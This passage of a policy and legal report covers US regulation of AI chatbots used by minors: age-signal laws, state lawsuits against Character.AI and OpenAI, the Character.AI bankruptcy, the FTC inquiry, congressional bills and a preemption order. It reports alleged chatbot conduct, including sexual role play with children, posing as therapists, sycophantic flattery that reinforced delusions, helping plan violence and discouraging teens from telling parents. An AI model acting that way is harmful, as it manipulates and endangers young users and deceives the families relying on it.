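|---|---|---|
| States | Utah, Texas, Louisiana, Alabama | California, Colorado, Illinois |
| Source of the age | The app store verifies it | The operating system asks for it when someone sets up an account |
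| Parental consent | Required before a minor downloads an app | Not required; a parent only supplies the minor's age |

Utah passed the first app-store law in 2025. It requires developers to tell the store about any "significant change" to an app, and parents must then consent again. A chatbot developer that adds voice or long-term memory would have to check whether the addition is a significant change. Alabama's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and changes to the Utah and Louisiana laws take effect later that year.

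Texas's law was due to start on January 1, 2026, but a federal judge blocked it nine days earlier (Pozza, Stewart and colleagues, 2025, *State App Store Accountability Acts Introduce New Obligations for App Developers*). The Fifth Circuit then paused the injunction because it thought the state would probably win its appeal (Law360, *5th Circ. Unblocks Texas App Age-Check Law During Appeal*). Covington's recap says the court lifted a "stay", which could confuse readers because the court suspended an injunction. On July 6, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to block the law (ABC News, 2026, *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law*), so Texas can enforce it while the case continues (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*). None of these rulings finally decides whether the law is constitutional.

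California's operating-system law, AB 1043, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Colorado's on July 1, 2028. In California, app developers must request an age signal when a user downloads and launches their app. Inside Privacy's end-of-year recap reports this duty but does not discuss what the developer is then legally considered to know.

Another firm, McNees, explains that AB 1043 treats a developer that receives a signal as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if it deliberately ignores the signal. That knowledge applies wherever the person uses the app, so a chatbot operator that receives a signal on a teenager's phone would also be treated as knowing her age range when she uses the website. Squire Patton Boggs finds the same result implicit in the laws of Texas, Utah and Louisiana. In Utah and Louisiana, according to Loeb & Loeb's *App Store Age Verification Laws Trigger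 New Federal and State Children's Privacy* (2025), a developer that learns from the store that a user is a minor must also comply with the children's privacy laws that protect that user.

McNees and Squire Patton Boggs connect the signals to COPPA, and the FTC's example of the 11-year-old supports that connection. If the operator of a general-purpose chatbot learns that a user is under 13, it would have to get a parent's consent or stop collecting the child's data.

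Applying the same reasoning to the companion chatbot laws requires only a small inference. A signal that a user is under 18 would give an operator at least a "reason to believe" it, which is enough under Connecticut's SB 5. In California, the signals will have less effect at first because they begin at the start of the apparent six-month gap between SB 243's duties toward known minors and most of the protections in Adam's Law.

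A signal can also be wrong, as when a 12-year-old uses her father's tablet and the operating system reports an adult. McNees notes that developers must treat the signal as the main indicator of age unless they have "clear and convincing" evidence against it. Most apps would have no such evidence, but a chatbot may have weeks of conversation about sixth grade. It is unclear how much of that would meet the standard, or whether the operator has to look for it.

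## Who enforces these rules, and could Congress replace them?

State attorneys general enforce most of the chatbot laws, though a few, such as California's SB 243, also let injured people sue. Since January 2026, attorneys general have sued two of the best-known chatbot companies under older statutes rather than wait for the new laws to take effect.

Covington's end-of-year recap on Inside Privacy reports on several sets of state rules in preparation and an FTC inquiry into chatbots, but it mentions neither of the letters that more than 40 attorneys general sent to AI companies in 2025. The firm runs several blogs, so its lawyers may have discussed the letters elsewhere.

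### Suing without a chatbot law

Every state has a consumer protection statute against deceptive business practices, and most also prohibit unfair ones. In EPIC's *How Existing Laws Apply to AI Chatbots for Kids and Teens* (2025), a group that includes former FTC officials argues that these statutes, along with privacy and data security law, already apply to chatbots.

Suppose a company advertises a companion chatbot as safe for teenagers, while its own tests show that it continues sexual role play with users who say they are 14. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects a decision. Parents would rely on the safety claim, so an attorney general could sue over the advertisement.

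The company could end the deception by withdrawing the advertisement, but the role play would continue. To challenge the design itself, the attorney general would argue that it is unfair. Under the FTC's test, which many states follow, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A 14-year-old can hardly avoid a harm she has no reason to expect. Proving the injury is harder, because the company will point to other causes in the teenager's life.

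With this approach, the state does not have to argue over whether a product meets the definition of a companion chatbot. But developers get less guidance, because a general ban on unfair practices does not specify which safeguards are enough, and they may find out only when a state sues.

### From letters to lawsuits

On August 25, 2025, after press reports about chatbots and minors, the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) sent AI companies a letter on behalf of 44 attorneys general. According to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025), internal Meta documents showed that the company's rules let its chatbots flirt and act out romances with children, including eight-year-olds. The attorneys general demanded safeguards against sexualizing children and told the companies that if they knowingly harmed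 children, "you will answer for it". They did not propose specific enforcement action.

In December, 42 attorneys general sent a second letter. According to *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* (VanDruff, Schneider and Cahill, 2026), they warned that "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, which flatter users or encourage false beliefs, might violate consumer protection and children's privacy laws. In Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026), Joanna Forster of the law firm Crowell & Moring called the letter "seminal" because it showed that more than 40 states expected companies to fix the problem.

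Kentucky was the first state to sue Character.AI, a platform where users talk to AI characters. It also named the company's two founders in its complaint, dated January 8, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), the state accuses the company of marketing the product as safe for young users while exposing them to sexual content, self-harm material and manipulation, and of collecting children's data without parental consent. Kentucky also alleges that some characters imitated figures from children's shows such as *Bluey*, and that others called themselves therapists or doctors and gave minors mental health advice. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on these claims in the court materials it reviewed. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May over a chatbot that allegedly posed as a licensed mental health professional, according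 to ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*.

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Eight more followed on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

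Six of the eight states had signed the August 2025 letter, as had Florida, Kentucky and Pennsylvania. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have also passed chatbot laws, but those do not take effect until 2027. The suits rely on consumer protection law instead.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry. It also has an argument about timing, because it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the states' allegations may concern earlier events. The states could still seek penalties for past conduct, but their case for new safeguards would be weaker if the current product is safe. They dispute that it is, and Common Sense Media has reported that some of the new protections do not work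 as intended.

These cases were less than two months old at the start of December. Texas brought its own suit in October against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California also sued OpenAI in November, but the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) describes that suit as a response to cybersecurity incidents and to the testing of advanced models without adequate safeguards.

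### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A bankruptcy filing pauses most lawsuits against a company, but federal law makes an exception for governments enforcing their regulations. Kentucky may therefore be able to continue its case, though it could not collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy process.

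The company may not have enough money to pay the penalties in any event. Kentucky seeks $2,000 for each willful violation, and the winning bids for the company's assets total about $52 million. A court that found 26,000 willful violations could impose penalties equal to that amount, before any other creditor received anything. According to the complaint, the platform has more than 20 million monthly users.

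The bankruptcy gave the states another way to act. Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general asked the court to require protections for children and consumers in any sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that several states had been investigating Character.AI since a 2024 suit over a child's suicide and had identified potential violations. The company had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, and the attorneys general feared that a buyer could reverse this.

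In November the states objected to the sale of Character.AI users' chats. Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, reported more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors, and wrote that a buyer would not have to honor requests to delete data. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reported that the judge let an opening bid from a newly formed company go ahead on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it.

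That bidder won the auction. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said the new owner would run the platform and would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. Excluding minors' data addresses much of the states' objection, but its value depends on how well Character.AI knows its users' ages. If the company relies on the ages that users entered, the buyer would receive the chats of a 15-year-old who claimed to be 19. The sale still needed court approval, and a hearing was scheduled for December 7 and 8.

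### Rules written by attorneys general

Some legislatures leave the details of a law to the attorney general. The most direct example for chatbots is Colorado's August 2026 proposal on how to judge an operator's safeguards. Inside Privacy's end-of-year recap covers several older, related rulemakings.

In 2025 Colorado finalized changes to its privacy rules that clarify when a company counts as knowing that a user is a minor. The changes also list factors for deciding whether a design feature significantly increases a minor's use of a service. If it does, the company needs consent. A chatbot company subject to Colorado's privacy law should check features such as unprompted messages against those factors.

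The attorneys general of New York and California are writing rules for their states' social media laws. New York's had a year from the close of public comment in December 2025 to finish rules on determining users' ages and obtaining parental consent. The law takes effect 180 days after the rules are final. California's held a hearing on similar questions in November 2025, ahead of a first draft. The rules will indicate which methods of age assurance these two offices accept, although neither law is about chatbots.

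### The FTC inquiry

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they make money from user engagement, approve characters, test for harm before and after release, enforce their age limits and use what people tell their chatbots. The orders are compulsory, but they are part of a study and do not accuse the companies of wrongdoing.

Covington briefly and accurately describes the FTC inquiry as covering what companies do about "alleged harm" and whether they comply with the COPPA rule. VanDruff and colleagues call it part of "a federal enforcement push", which goes further than the FTC's own description. Their advice that chatbot companies prepare for subpoenas is still sound, because the answers to the inquiry could lead the agency to investigate particular companies.

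Studies of this kind can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. States brought all of the suits against OpenAI and Character.AI discussed above.

### The bills in Congress

Inside Privacy's end-of-year recap introduces three federal chatbot bills as requiring age verification. That fits the CHAT Act and the GUARD Act but is doubtful for the SAFE BOTs Act, since Covington's own description of that bill mentions only disclosures and crisis resources. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) also mentions no age checks for the bill.

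| Bill | What it would require | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CHAT Act | A parent's consent and a linked parental account for minors | Introduced; its Senate sponsor offered a revised version in July |
| GUARD Act | Age verification, and no AI companions for minors | Introduced, according to Steptoe |
| SAFE BOTs Act | Notice to minors that the chatbot is neither human nor a licensed professional; crisis resources | Passed the House as part of the KIDS Act |
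| KOSA (Kids Online Safety Act) | A duty on online platforms to prevent certain harms to minors | Approved by a Senate committee |

Covington has described the GUARD Act as reported out of committee, but Steptoe's entry puts it one step earlier, so the bill's status is worth checking on Congress's website. Covington's recap also lists COPPA 2.0, which would extend children's privacy protections to teenagers, among the bills at a House hearing on December 2, 2025.

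The House passed the KIDS Act, a package of child safety measures, by 267 to 117 on June 29, 2026. According to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), the package would require platforms to have "reasonable policies" against harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales, and chatbots to have parental controls. Its version of KOSA omits the Senate bill's "duty of care", a stricter obligation to prevent harms such as eating disorders and depression. Supporters of the duty consider the House standard too weak. Some free speech groups object even to the House bill, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation expects it to push companies into checking everyone's age.

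On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously sent KOSA to the full Senate (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the committee advanced four child safety proposals that day, including measures on chatbots, and that several senators have called the House package "toothless". Both chambers must pass the same text before any of these proposals can become law.

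Lawmakers have also proposed newer bills. One, the CHATBOT Act from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would let parents set time limits and turn off rewards and notifications. Another, the People-First Chatbot Act, would stop companies from training chatbots on minors' conversations.

### The executive order

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". Inside Global Tech described the order as the result of months of Republican efforts to put the federal government in charge of AI regulation. Its headline, "President Trump Signs Executive Order to Block State AI Laws", overstates the order's effect. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the state chatbot laws remained valid after he signed it.

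Trump instead told federal officials to pressure the states. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws.

The exception for child safety applies to this last instruction and bars the advisers from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state laws that protect children. The order contains no such exception for the task force, so the Justice Department could in principle sue over a chatbot law that protects minors. Such a suit would be odd, because the administration has promised to leave child safety to the states.

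The exception also clearly fits Connecticut's rules for users under 18. It is harder to apply to the New York and Rhode Island laws, which impose no extra duties for minors, or to Washington's rule that a chatbot must not tell any user it is human.

### One national rule or many state laws?

The order's main argument is that separate state regimes make compliance harder, especially for new companies, and slow the United States in competing with other countries on AI. The chatbot laws give this some support, since Idaho will require parental tools for children under 13 and Georgia will require them for everyone under 18. A company can build a version for each state or apply the strictest rule everywhere, which in effect lets one state's legislators decide for families in all the others.

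ITIF, a technology policy think tank, objects more to what the laws contain. It argues that most chatbot bills don't distinguish AI companions from general-purpose assistants, and that age checks for all users and bans on minors would do more harm than good. It wants Congress to require operating systems to offer a "child flag" that a parent could set once on a device and that apps would have to respect.

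Supporters of state action can argue that states have moved faster than Congress. Twelve states had chatbot laws by September 2026, while Steptoe's August tracker listed only one enacted federal AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns sexual images published without consent. In their August 2025 letter, the attorneys general conceded that governments had acted too slowly on social media and promised not to repeat the mistake. Some also fear that a weak federal standard would protect companies more than children. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, said the House bill would shield social media companies from the lawsuits they now face.

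The argument for uniformity is strongest on definitions and age signals, where differences between states add costs without protecting anyone. It is weaker on time limits, memory and emotional reliance, because nobody yet knows which rules work best in these areas, and different state laws would let researchers compare them.

A federal law could be strict and could leave state laws in place. Senator Marsha Blackburn's comprehensive AI bill, which Inside Global Tech covered together with a White House proposal, includes a duty of care, according to ITIF. Before the House vote, the KIDS Act's sponsors changed its preemption clause to allow stricter state laws. Representative Frank Pallone, who negotiated the change, called the bill "a floor, not the ceiling". If the Senate accepted that clause, operators would have to follow both the federal law and any stricter state laws.

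Congress could choose full preemption later, but it would then have to decide what to do about general consumer protection law. A statute that displaced only state chatbot laws would probably not end the states' suits against OpenAI and Character.AI, because the states did not sue under those laws.
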